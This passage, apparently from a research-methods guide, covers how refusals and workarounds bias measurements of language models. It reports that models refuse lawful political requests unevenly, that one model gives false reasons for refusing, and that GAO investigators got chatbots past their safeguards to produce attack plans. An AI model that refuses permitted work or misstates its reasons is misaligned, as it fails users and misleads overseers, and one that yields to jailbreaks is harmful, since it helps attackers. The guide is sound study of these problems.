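Each figure is the North Korean score divided by the American one, so a figure above 1 means more bias against North Koreans. The other three measures were not useful, because toxic-bert flagged no refusals and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind. HurtLex seemed to detect the problem only because its software split "can't" in two and "can" is on its list. The increase disappeared when that entry was removed.

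A polite refusal contains no slurs or stereotypes, so a measure that looks for them scores it as clean. The more often a model refuses to discuss a group, the less biased against that group it appears. The Llama judge objected to some refusals, and in 10 of the 154 cases it described the refusal itself as unequal treatment. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts. It evaluated one response at a time, so it could not compare how often the model refused each group. Kashif and colleagues do not expect a better judge to solve this, because the gap appears only when groups are compared. Counting the refusals for each nationality reveals it.

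Deleting the refusals also changes how much each model contributes to the scores. In the second set, Llama gave only 2 of the 122 remaining answers about North Koreans but 27 of the 147 about Americans. Part of any difference in scores between the two groups could therefore come from the different mix of models.

All the refusals in the experiment came from one small model, and the prompts were designed to bring out bias, so the figures can't show how common the problem is. Llama may have refused because it associates North Korea with international sanctions, which would not be prejudice against North Koreans. The cause affects how to interpret the gap, but the answers are missing from the sample either way.

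Partial answers did not follow the same pattern either. Of the scored answers in the first set, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a reminder that the writer was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Counting these answers as refusals would have made the gap look smaller.

### Removing refusals to avoid bias

Researchers sometimes delete refusals to prevent bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models edit or draft social media posts on contested topics such as abortion and gun control, with instructions to keep the original meaning. They measured how far each model shifted the opinion in the text, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Some models refused to edit offensive posts. The team used another model to find these refusals and removed them "to avoid biasing our results".

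It was right not to score a refusal as an opinion on abortion. But removing refusals can still bias the average, because the offensive posts this leaves out may differ from the rest. If they oppose feminism more often than they support it, for example, the remaining posts will underrepresent opposition to feminism.

In this study the effect is probably small. When editing posts, eight of the nine models refused less than 2% of the time, and the ninth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 8.89%. If gpt-oss-20b would have shifted the refused posts by 0.2 more than the posts it edited, leaving them out would change its average shift by 0.0889 × 0.2, or about 0.018. The effect could be larger on a single topic if most of the offensive posts were about that topic. Readers can do this calculation only because Tsirtsis and colleagues report each model's refusal rate.

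### Why a workaround adds a second selection

A workaround lowers the share of prompts refused, but it reduces the bias only if the recovered answers make the sample more like the full set of prompts. The sample is selected twice. The model first refuses some prompts, and the workaround then recovers answers to only some of those.

Outputs obtained by working around a refusal closely resemble the answers of "converted" survey respondents, who first refuse and then agree after some persuasion. According to the National Research Council, nobody has shown that raising the response rate in this way automatically reduces bias, and extraordinary efforts may increase it for some estimates. Reluctant respondents can also give worse data. In an analysis of two large American household surveys, the quality of some answers fell as the likelihood of nonresponse rose. Survey researchers study converted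 respondents partly to learn whether they resemble people who never respond and could stand in for them.

Im and colleagues provide rare data on the posts a model still refuses after a workaround. On one dataset, the workaround cut GPT-4o mini's refusals from 11.78% of posts to 1.09%. The originally refused posts had an average toxicity score of 0.72, while those still refused averaged 0.61. The workaround therefore didn't recover a random sample of the refused posts. If all the posts still refused were among the original refusals, the recovered posts must have averaged about 0.73.

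The workaround recovered the most toxic posts more often than the others, although one might have expected them to be the hardest to recover. Estimates based on the recovered posts would therefore have overestimated the toxicity of the rest. This result comes from one model, one dataset and one workaround, so another workaround could well have the opposite effect.

### A worked example with two groups

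Suppose a researcher tests whether a model is more hostile to group B than to group A by giving it 500 prompts about each. The model refuses 50 of the prompts about A and 250 of those about B. A workaround then gets answers to 40 of the refused prompts about A and 100 of those about B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 |
| Answered plainly | 450, of which 45 hostile | 250, of which 25 hostile |
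| Answered only with the workaround | 40, of which 20 hostile | 100, of which 50 hostile |
| Never answered | 10 | 150 |
| Hostile share of plain answers | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile share of all answers pooled | 13.3% | 21.4% |

The share of hostile answers is the same for A and B, at 10% of the plain answers and 50% of the recovered ones. The plain answers alone therefore suggest that the model treats the groups equally. The pooled answers suggest that it is much more hostile to B, but only because the workaround supplied 29% of the answers about B and 8% of those about A.

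If the workaround didn't alter the answers, the difference is real, and dropping the refusals had hidden it. But the pooled figures may still be wrong, because the workaround got answers to 80% of the prompts A had refused and only 40% of those B had refused. The earlier formula still applies, now using the share of prompts that never got an answer, which is 2% for A and 30% for B. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is therefore about B.

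Unequal losses can bias a comparison even when the lost answers differ from the others by the same amount in both groups. Groves and Couper show that in surveys, the resulting errors cancel out if the two groups have equal nonresponse rates, but not if the rates differ. Suppose the refused prompts in the example would have drawn hostile answers half the time, 40 points above the 10% rate in the plain answers. The plain answers would then be too low by 0.1 × 40 = 4 points for A and by 0.5 × 40 = 20 points for B. The true rates would be 14% and 30%, a 16-point gap that is missing from the plain answers.

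A study of how the product behaves for ordinary users needs yet another calculation, which counts refusals as results and ignores the workaround. The model gave hostile answers to 9% of all plain prompts about A and 5% of those about B. It refused 10% of the prompts about A and 50% of those about B. Users would therefore see more hostility towards A and far more refusals about B.

### Bounds for the missing answers

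When the reasons for missing data are unknown, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about them or running what-if analyses. The simplest what-if analysis calculates the rate twice, first counting every prompt that never got an answer as harmless, then counting every one as hostile. The true rate must lie between the two results.

The rate for A is between 65/500 = 13% and 75/500 = 15%, and the rate for B is between 75/500 = 15% and 225/500 = 45%. The rates could therefore be equal, at 15%, or as much as 32 points apart. The pooled figures of 13.3% and 21.4% fall within these ranges, but they don't show how much wider the range is for B.

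More prompts would reduce error from chance but would not narrow the limits. With 5,000 prompts about each group and the same refusal rates, the limits would still be 13–15% and 15–45%. They can only become narrower if the researcher gets answers to a larger share of the prompts or has good reason to rule out some of the possible answers to the refused ones.

Less extreme assumptions give a better idea of what is plausible. If the prompts that never got an answer resemble those answered without a workaround, the rates are 13.2% for A and 18% for B. If they resemble those the workaround recovered, the rates are 14% and 30%. The second assumption needs more support than the fact that both sets of prompts were refused at first, because in the detoxification results the posts that remained refused were less toxic than the recovered ones.

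All these calculations assume that the workaround did not change the answers, which is often doubtful, as the experiments on forced choices and jailbreaks show. Suppose that without the workaround, the recovered prompts would have drawn hostile answers only 10% of the time, like the plain ones. The pooled rate would then have been 10% for both groups, and the workaround would have created the entire gap. Even though it distorted answers about A and B equally, it would have raised B's pooled rate more because it supplied a larger share of the answers about B.

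A researcher who doesn't trust the recovered answers at all has to treat them as missing too. The limits then return to what they were before the workaround, 9–19% for A and 5–55% for B. A researcher with good evidence that the workaround can make answers more hostile but never less can keep the upper limits at 15% and 45% and needs to reduce only the lower limits, to 9% and 5%.

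## How does this differ from red-teaming for safety?

Researchers who reword prompts to get past refusals sometimes defend the practice as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The two overlap, but a red team can work with evidence that would be far too weak for a study of how a model normally behaves, and it often has permission that other researchers lack.

In *A Peek Behind the Curtain*, Hickerson and Perkins (2026) argue that researchers can get an "unfiltered view" of a model by using prompts that deliberately bypass its safeguards, which they call "step-around prompt engineering." They reason that models learn prejudice and falsehood from internet text, and that safeguards hide these problems without removing them. They compare bypassing the safeguards to a security team attacking a network to find its holes, and say developers can correct the training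 data once researchers have found the problems.

The paper reports no experiment. Hickerson and Perkins list the technique's effectiveness among their findings, but they rely on other people's research and a brief mention of their own preliminary trials, whose prompts and outputs they withhold. The one prompt they print is hypothetical and asks a model to describe a minority group's overlooked contributions to science and technology. It's hard to see why a model would refuse that, so this is a plain prompt rather than a workaround, though a reply that belittled the group would still be evidence of bias.

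The claim that jailbreaking reveals a model's unfiltered view is also doubtful. When Himelstein and colleagues ran one jailbreak method twice on the same model, they got two different patterns of bias, and at most one of them could be the unfiltered view.

### What red-teaming is for

Red-teaming is a deliberate, usually authorised attempt to make a system fail so that someone can fix the failure or judge its severity. The term came to AI from cybersecurity. Red teams look for vulnerabilities, check whether a model has memorised copyrighted text, and test whether its safety training stops it from breaking the developer's rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof". It finds examples of bad behaviour, including some kinds nobody had thought to look for, without trying to count them.

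A search for unknown biases does work like red-teaming for safety. Hickerson and Perkins suggest bringing in climatologists, communication scholars and ethicists, who might notice subtle biases that a model's developers would miss. This is good advice because more people looking in more places find more problems, which is also why the Penn State contest was useful.

The similarity to red-teaming ends when the researcher wants to describe the model. Hickerson and Perkins recommend following up with methods such as sentiment analysis, comparisons of matched prompts, and repeated tests as the model changes. These methods all estimate a frequency or a difference, so they need a representative sample of outputs. A red team instead picks the prompts most likely to cause a failure, changes them in response to each reply, and stops when it succeeds. This finds failures sooner than random sampling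 would, but it can't show how often they occur.

Hickerson and Perkins also argue that step-around prompts test a model under conditions close to real-world use. But elsewhere they write that the researcher has to be "purposefully deceitful", which most users are not. The answers therefore describe how the model responds to people trying to trick it.

| | Red-teaming for safety | Research that describes a model |
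|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can someone make the model fail in this way? | How often does the model do this, or in what form? |
| Choice of prompts | The ones most likely to cause a failure, adapted after each reply | A sample of the requests the study is about, fixed in advance |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first serious failure, or when time runs out | Stop after a set number of responses, whatever they contain |
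| What counts as success | One response that does what the safeguards should prevent | An accurate estimate, even if it shows that the behaviour is rare |
| What the team reports | The failure and how serious it is, often without the prompts | A rate or comparison, with its uncertainty, the refusals and the wording used |
| Who acts on it | Developers, regulators and legislators | Other researchers, and anyone who relies on their account of the model |

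### One success and a rate

Extra tries help a red team find its example, just as they raise a jailbreak's answer rate. If each of k independent tries has a probability p of producing some behaviour, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prompt produces a certain behavior in 1% of tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A red team that runs the prompt 100 times will therefore probably get an example, and can then correctly report that the model is capable of the behavior. A researcher describing the model would report from the same tries that it does this about 1% of the time.

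With enough tries, a test of whether a behaviour ever appears cannot distinguish a rare behaviour from a common one. In 500 tries, a model with a 1% chance of the behaviour per try has a 99.3% chance of showing it at least once, and a model with a 10% chance per try is practically certain to show it. Both models fail the test, although one misbehaves ten times as often. Finding nothing is not conclusive either, because a model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cases in 100 tries.

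Researchers also usually can't calculate the average success rate from the share of prompts that ever succeed, because some prompts work more often than others. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts each have an average success rate of 1%. In the first set, every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try. In the second, one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. If a researcher tries every prompt 100 times, about 63 prompts in the first set will succeed at least once, but only one in the second will.

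The stopping rule can distort a rate too. Suppose half of a model's replies on some subject are hostile, and a researcher ends each session at the first hostile reply. Half the sessions end after one reply, so their hostile share is 100%. A quarter end after two replies, with a share of 50%, and an eighth after three, with a share of 33%. The average share over many sessions is 69%, although the true rate is 50%. Pooling the replies from all the sessions before calculating the share would avoid most of this error, but a researcher who has only one session can't do that.

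In real red-teaming, attempts are rarely independent because people learn from each failure and change the next prompt, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the odds. It fits best when someone repeats the same request, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. When they gave it 50 harmful requests plainly in their main test, neither a search for refusal phrases nor a judge of answer quality counted any successes. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times, with the randomness of the model's replies at their software's default setting. The quality judge found at least one successful reply for half of the requests, and the phrase search counted all 50 as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a chance of 0.7% would be enough to produce the quality judge's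 result.

### Can studies compare their success rates?

Red teams increasingly report numbers, usually an attack success rate, as well as examples. Readers use these rates to decide which model is safer or which jailbreak works best, and a social scientist might use them to choose a workaround. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless.

They set two conditions for comparing rates fairly. The rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and both have to measure those quantities accurately. In a medical trial, for example, two-year survival on a new drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on the old one. They find that security studies often make comparisons of this kind, partly because an "attack success rate" is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, rather than the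 share of attacks that worked. A team can therefore raise its rate by making more attempts.

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and an established one scored 31%. But the new method had 392 tries per request, while the established one had only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives at least one success 98% of the time.

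The new method worked by varying the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. To test their effect, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings. The settings on their own did little, since the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all of them. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and many of those succeeded at least once over repeated tries.

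Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, on 160 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who credits a workaround with getting an answer should first check how often the plain prompt gets one in the same number of tries.

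Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of responses allowed per request can reverse the ranking of jailbreaks. One jailbreak beat another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, then trailed it by 50 points when both were limited to five responses per request. The limit also changed how one of the jailbreaks searched for a successful prompt, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

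Judges cause trouble even when the number of tries is equal. The rate that a study can expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge passes) × (true rate) + (share of failures the judge passes) × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured pass rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge passes 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures for one model, but 90% and 30% for the other. An earlier research team noticed a similar problem in practice. Its judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

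Some requests used to test jailbreaks may not break the policies they are meant to break. The 160 requests in the jailbreak comparison were supposed to violate major developers' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether answering the ten requests about political activities would violate OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, two clear non-violations and seven borderline cases. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but much of that rate may have come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering questions they were allowed to answer.

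This last problem is probably the most important for a political scientist, because a published success rate on political prompts may mix jailbreaks with ordinary answers. That makes it a poor guide to how heavily a model restricts the subject. The numbers in these experiments come mainly from models released in 2023 and will differ for current ones, but the effects of extra tries and faulty judges don't depend on the model's age.

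### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used chatbots. It released the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards of all four reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them.

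GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This is much more checking than in most jailbreak studies, which usually rely on another model to grade the responses. GAO also found that the information was not new, but it was concerned that the chatbots could assemble it into a viable plan within hours rather than weeks or months.

Four tests were enough for this purpose, because a single viable plan shows that a platform's safeguards can fail. The stopping rule fits the same aim. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), by the technology executive Brinsa, GAO would end a test once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

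The tests can't show which chatbot is safest, because GAO assigned two platforms at random to each scenario and did not publish which result belonged to which company. The tests also can't show how often such information reaches people who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and judged that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still obtained information it considered viable for an attack. One reason may be that a user can assemble a plan from many answers that each look harmless. A review of single responses could miss such a plan, while a reader of the whole conversation would see it. The 0.9% figure also does not estimate how ChatGPT treats ordinary users, because the investigators chose their requests to make it fail.

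The results went to people who could act on them. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the Associated Press reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings when she takes over the Homeland Security Committee in January. The four companies largely replied that they were continuing to refine their platforms. Showing that such misuse is possible is a good reason to hold a hearing. But GAO also called misuse of the technology "a growing risk", and one round of tests can't show that a risk is growing without other evidence.

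### Permission

GAO was acting for Congress, but a sociologist with an ordinary account has no such backing and has to follow the account's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, prohibits users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, such as by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The rule applies equally to the chat website, the API and access through cloud companies. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or close their account. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid bypassing its "protective measures". OpenAI's terms of use had a similar ban in 2024.

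Anthropic's ban on bypassing guardrails has no exception for academic research. The closest exception allows security testing of systems that the tester owns or has permission to test, and work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. But that is an exception to the rules against breaking into computers and networks, and it doesn't lift the separate ban on jailbreaking Claude. Anthropic also lets some specialists apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so neither covers research on hate speech.

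It is less clear whether the ban covers a mild rewording after a false refusal. Anthropic states that hitting a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy. If a researcher explains that the speaker in a transcript survived the shooting he describes, it would be odd to call this bypassing a guardrail, since the explanation is true and the request was always allowed. Inventing an identity to get the same transcript coded would be much harder to defend. The policy doesn't distinguish guardrails that work as intended from those that misfire, so a cautious researcher would ask Anthropic before doing more than clarifying the request.

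A researcher with permission to bypass a guardrail is still bound by Anthropic's rules on what they produce and how they use it. Anthropic prohibits using its products to create misleading information about a group, so a scholar who wants an example of a false propaganda speech may break this rule even if Claude does not refuse to write it. Another rule prohibits using outputs to train an AI model without authorisation. Read literally, it applies to a researcher who collects synthetic hate speech from Claude to train a hate-speech detector.

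The rules also change. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the latest yearly revision, which gathers the rules on fake accounts, hidden sponsorship and influence operations into a new section. A project that collected data from October to December 2026 fell under two versions of the policy.

Llama is an open-weight model, so the Maryland team could run it on its own university's servers. Meta had no account to suspend and could not see the prompts, although its licence still sets conditions on how people may use the model.

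Researchers have asked for protection from these rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms deter good-faith research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers for a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They did not think companies' own access programmes were an adequate substitute, partly because such programmes are not independent of the company. In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a wider group called for broad flaw-reporting programmes, modelled on bug bounties and backed by legal protection. Anthropic's current ban still applies to work without prior authorisation, which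 these proposals were meant to make unnecessary.

Even a generous safe harbour might not help most researchers who run into refusals. The proposals protect people who look for flaws in AI systems in the public interest. A researcher who finds that a model refuses one nationality's requests for help more often than another's would have a good claim to protection, because the developer could fix that flaw. But a researcher who wants interviews coded or a sample speech written is not testing the model. They are an ordinary user with a worthwhile purpose, even if they call the work red-teaming.

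### The ethics of getting around a restriction

Hickerson and Perkins assess the ethics of the practice by its consequences and by the researcher's duties. They consider its consequences acceptable if it does more good than harm, which they think research could in principle measure. The practice looks worse when judged by duty, because the researcher deliberately ignores the developer's limits and undermines users' expectation of a properly restricted system. They argue that researchers can still meet their duties if they work openly, obtain consent from those concerned and keep sensitive material confidential. They add that responsible security research meets Kant's test of being a practice everyone could adopt.

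This defence depends on the purpose of red-teaming, which is to strengthen the system and so benefit its developer and users. A researcher who uses a workaround to collect political opinions and reports nothing to the developer can't justify the workaround this way. The condition of consent may also be stricter than Hickerson and Perkins want. If the developer is among those concerned, the condition amounts to the authorisation that Anthropic already demands.

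The better argument for acting without permission is that a company can choose its own critics if researchers must ask before testing its restrictions. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden restriction itself, but a less forthcoming company might not have. This argument strongly supports people who audit the restrictions, but it gives little support to a researcher who merely finds them inconvenient, especially if another tool would work.

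Even when the motive is good, a successful workaround may produce hateful or dangerous text that someone then has to read, label and store. Hickerson and Perkins also warn of an arms race, in which developers strengthen their safeguards, others find new ways past them, and models become harder to understand. Stricter safeguards could also hinder social scientists by causing more false refusals.

The hardest ethical question is whether to publish the prompts. Hickerson and Perkins withhold theirs because a list of working techniques would be a manual for misuse, and because leading models had produced "deeply concerning content" that might break platform rules, reinforce stereotypes or spread misinformation. They conclude that the possible harm outweighs any academic benefit. GAO's summary likewise says only that its investigators used common techniques.

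Secrecy does fairly little harm to a red team's work. The team can give its prompts to the developer, who can reproduce the failure and fix it, and the public doesn't need the wording to understand that a safeguard failed. In descriptive research, however, the wording is part of the measurement. A small change of wording can reverse a model's answer, so if a study keeps its prompt secret, readers can't tell how much of the reported opinion came from the prompt. For the same reason, they can't evaluate the concerning content that Hickerson and Perkins saw. The secrecy is also in some tension with Hickerson and Perkins's own condition that ethical research should have transparent protocols.

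The harm from publishing a workaround depends more on the workaround than on the subject of the study. A sentence that helps a model recognise a survivor's testimony would not help a bomb-maker, and there is no good reason to hide it. A technique that gets past refusals on almost any subject is dangerous even if the researcher only used it to ask about taxes. A political scientist who relies on such a technique has as much reason for secrecy as GAO had. But GAO could ask experts whether an attack plan was viable, whereas no outside expert can confirm that an opinion obtained with a secret prompt was really the model's.

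## What can researchers do instead of prompting around a restriction?

Researchers who run into refusals often don't need a workaround. They can study the refusals, run a model with fewer restrictions, use the settings and access that a provider allows, or turn to human coders and existing human-written text. Each alternative has its own drawbacks and errors, and the choice depends mostly on the research question.

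### Comparing political refusals

To study restrictions, researchers need only plain prompts and a reliable way to recognise a refusal. Political censorship is well suited to this kind of study because researchers can already learn what a government wants to suppress from outside records, such as deleted posts and blocked web pages.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from records of this kind and from Human Rights Watch reports. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

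The gap might have come from the Chinese text the models were trained on, so Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than the developer's country. The gap was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker engineering probably doesn't explain all of it. Pan and Xu still caution that their comparison can't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

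DeepSeek also gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. It is hard to tell whether a model that writes this is avoiding the subject or lacks the information. The refusal rates are ambiguous in the same way, because "I do not know" was one of the phrases counted as a refusal.

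Comparisons between groups of models are also fragile because there are so few models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones and found that the gap in refusals was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests. But 24% of all possible assignments of the country labels produced a difference at least as large, and leaving out two of the American models changed the estimate to −0.9 points.

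Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. For example, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. A model's general caution can't explain this difference, though the experiment doesn't show when in its development the model began to treat the requests differently. American models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

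The requests also varied in whether they expressed an opinion or organised other people. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress calls to collective action. The Chinese models partly followed this pattern. They refused 59.7% of the requests to organise people and 32.6% of the requests that only expressed a view, and the gap remained when the activity supported the government. But they also refused 42% of the requests that merely criticised a government, so they restricted criticism more broadly than the social media censors did. Three of the four models could reliably tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, so the broad refusals don't come from an inability to distinguish the two.

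The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ran a wider audit in March 2026. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers 13,524 responses from ten models made by six companies. The prompts concerned leaders and institutions in ten places, five of which actively punish criticism of the authorities. The models refused 14% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the permissive places, and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

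The difference appeared only in those two tasks. The models refused to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, and refused material about violence 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. If the Board had averaged all seven prompts, the refusal rates would have been roughly 48% and 54%, and the 20-point gap would have shrunk to about 5.

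The Board's results also give reason to distrust the explanations models give for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. In some of these refusals it said it couldn't criticise any political leader, but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time it was asked.

It is less clear that local speech laws explain the pattern. The Board chose the ten places by hand, and they differ in many ways other than their laws. Taiwan, one of the permissive places, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that some models were reacting to the sensitivity of the subject. Liu and colleagues' design gives stronger evidence about China because it controls the request more strictly, but the Board's design covers more governments.

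### What refusal counts miss

Audits that count only refusals can miss restrictions that shape the content of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for these restrictions by asking 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. Another model then recorded whether each description mentioned the person's part in crimes, human rights or development goals. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models made about the same person.

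Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out information about them. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated it as fairly open. The omission rates are rough, though. Most of the models used to set the standard were Western, so a non-Western model could be marked down for disagreeing with them. Models that write shorter answers also have less room for detail. The models agreed on a point about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission could change a model's score for crimes by 11 percentage points.

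The form of a restriction can also change with the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English. A researcher who counted only outright refusals would have greatly overestimated how even-handed the models were in Chinese.

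A model may also refuse a political request for safety reasons, such as declining to write a protest flyer because the protester might be arrested. To separate such refusals from censorship, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, reduced each of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to a bare question about whether the model could discuss the topic. They reasoned that refusing such a question must be censorship, since it no longer contains a harmful request. Most of the seven models refused at least some of these questions. The inference seems too strong, because a topic's name alone can sound dangerous enough to trigger an ordinary safety refusal.

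Researchers can use true statements instead, as *InfoOps Bench* (2026) did when it tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. A model that screens for falsehood should accept these about as readily as other benign claims. Ten of the models came within 10 points of doing so, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

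Audits are relatively easy to run because they need no special access, but their results go out of date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used Wikipedia articles to track refusals from July to September 2025, and found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for the newer GPT-5. An audit also covers only the topics that researchers think of, but automated searches can help find others. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested an automated search on an open-weight model whose safety training is public. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 31 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

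### Censorship in the training text

Censorship can reach a model without any decision by its developer. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt studied this in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025). They searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls and found text from 325 of them.

One team tested whether censored Chinese text affects Western models by comparing their answers in two Chinese scripts. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones, so a model has probably learned Simplified Chinese from more heavily censored text. The team asked seven American models about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners, using the same wording in both scripts. When asked about the Uyghurs in Traditional characters, ChatGPT described camps and persecution, but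 in Simplified characters it mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the censored encyclopaedia Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles. By this measure, four of the seven models wrote text closer to censored writing when prompted in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on a control set of 491 ordinary nouns, so GPT-4o and two Gemini models are the clearest cases. The classifier labelled many of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored, but almost none of their Simplified answers.

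The seven models produced 9,835 refusals in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified, so counting refusals would have misleadingly suggested that the less censored script was the more restricted one. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship, which makes their refusal test much weaker than their comparison of the text.

Later research also found that the language of a question can change a model's political answers. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), American academics asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China generally isn't considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The academics, who published their study in *Nature* in May 2026, found no evidence that governments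 had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

### Base models as substitutes

Researchers can seek the restricted answers from a different model, such as a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as a chatbot or refuse requests. Some developers of open-weight models publish both the base and chatbot versions, so researchers can measure how much they differ.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did this with three pairs of models and 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey. In one task, the model answered as an individual respondent, many times over, and the team added up the answers. In the other, it directly predicted what share of people would choose each option. The team measured the error as

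error = ½ × (sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares, ignoring signs).

The error is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the survey results to match the model's prediction. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options and a model predicts 25% for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the error is half their sum, or 0.20.

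| Model | Answering as respondents: base | Answering as respondents: chat-trained | Predicting shares: base | Predicting shares: chat-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
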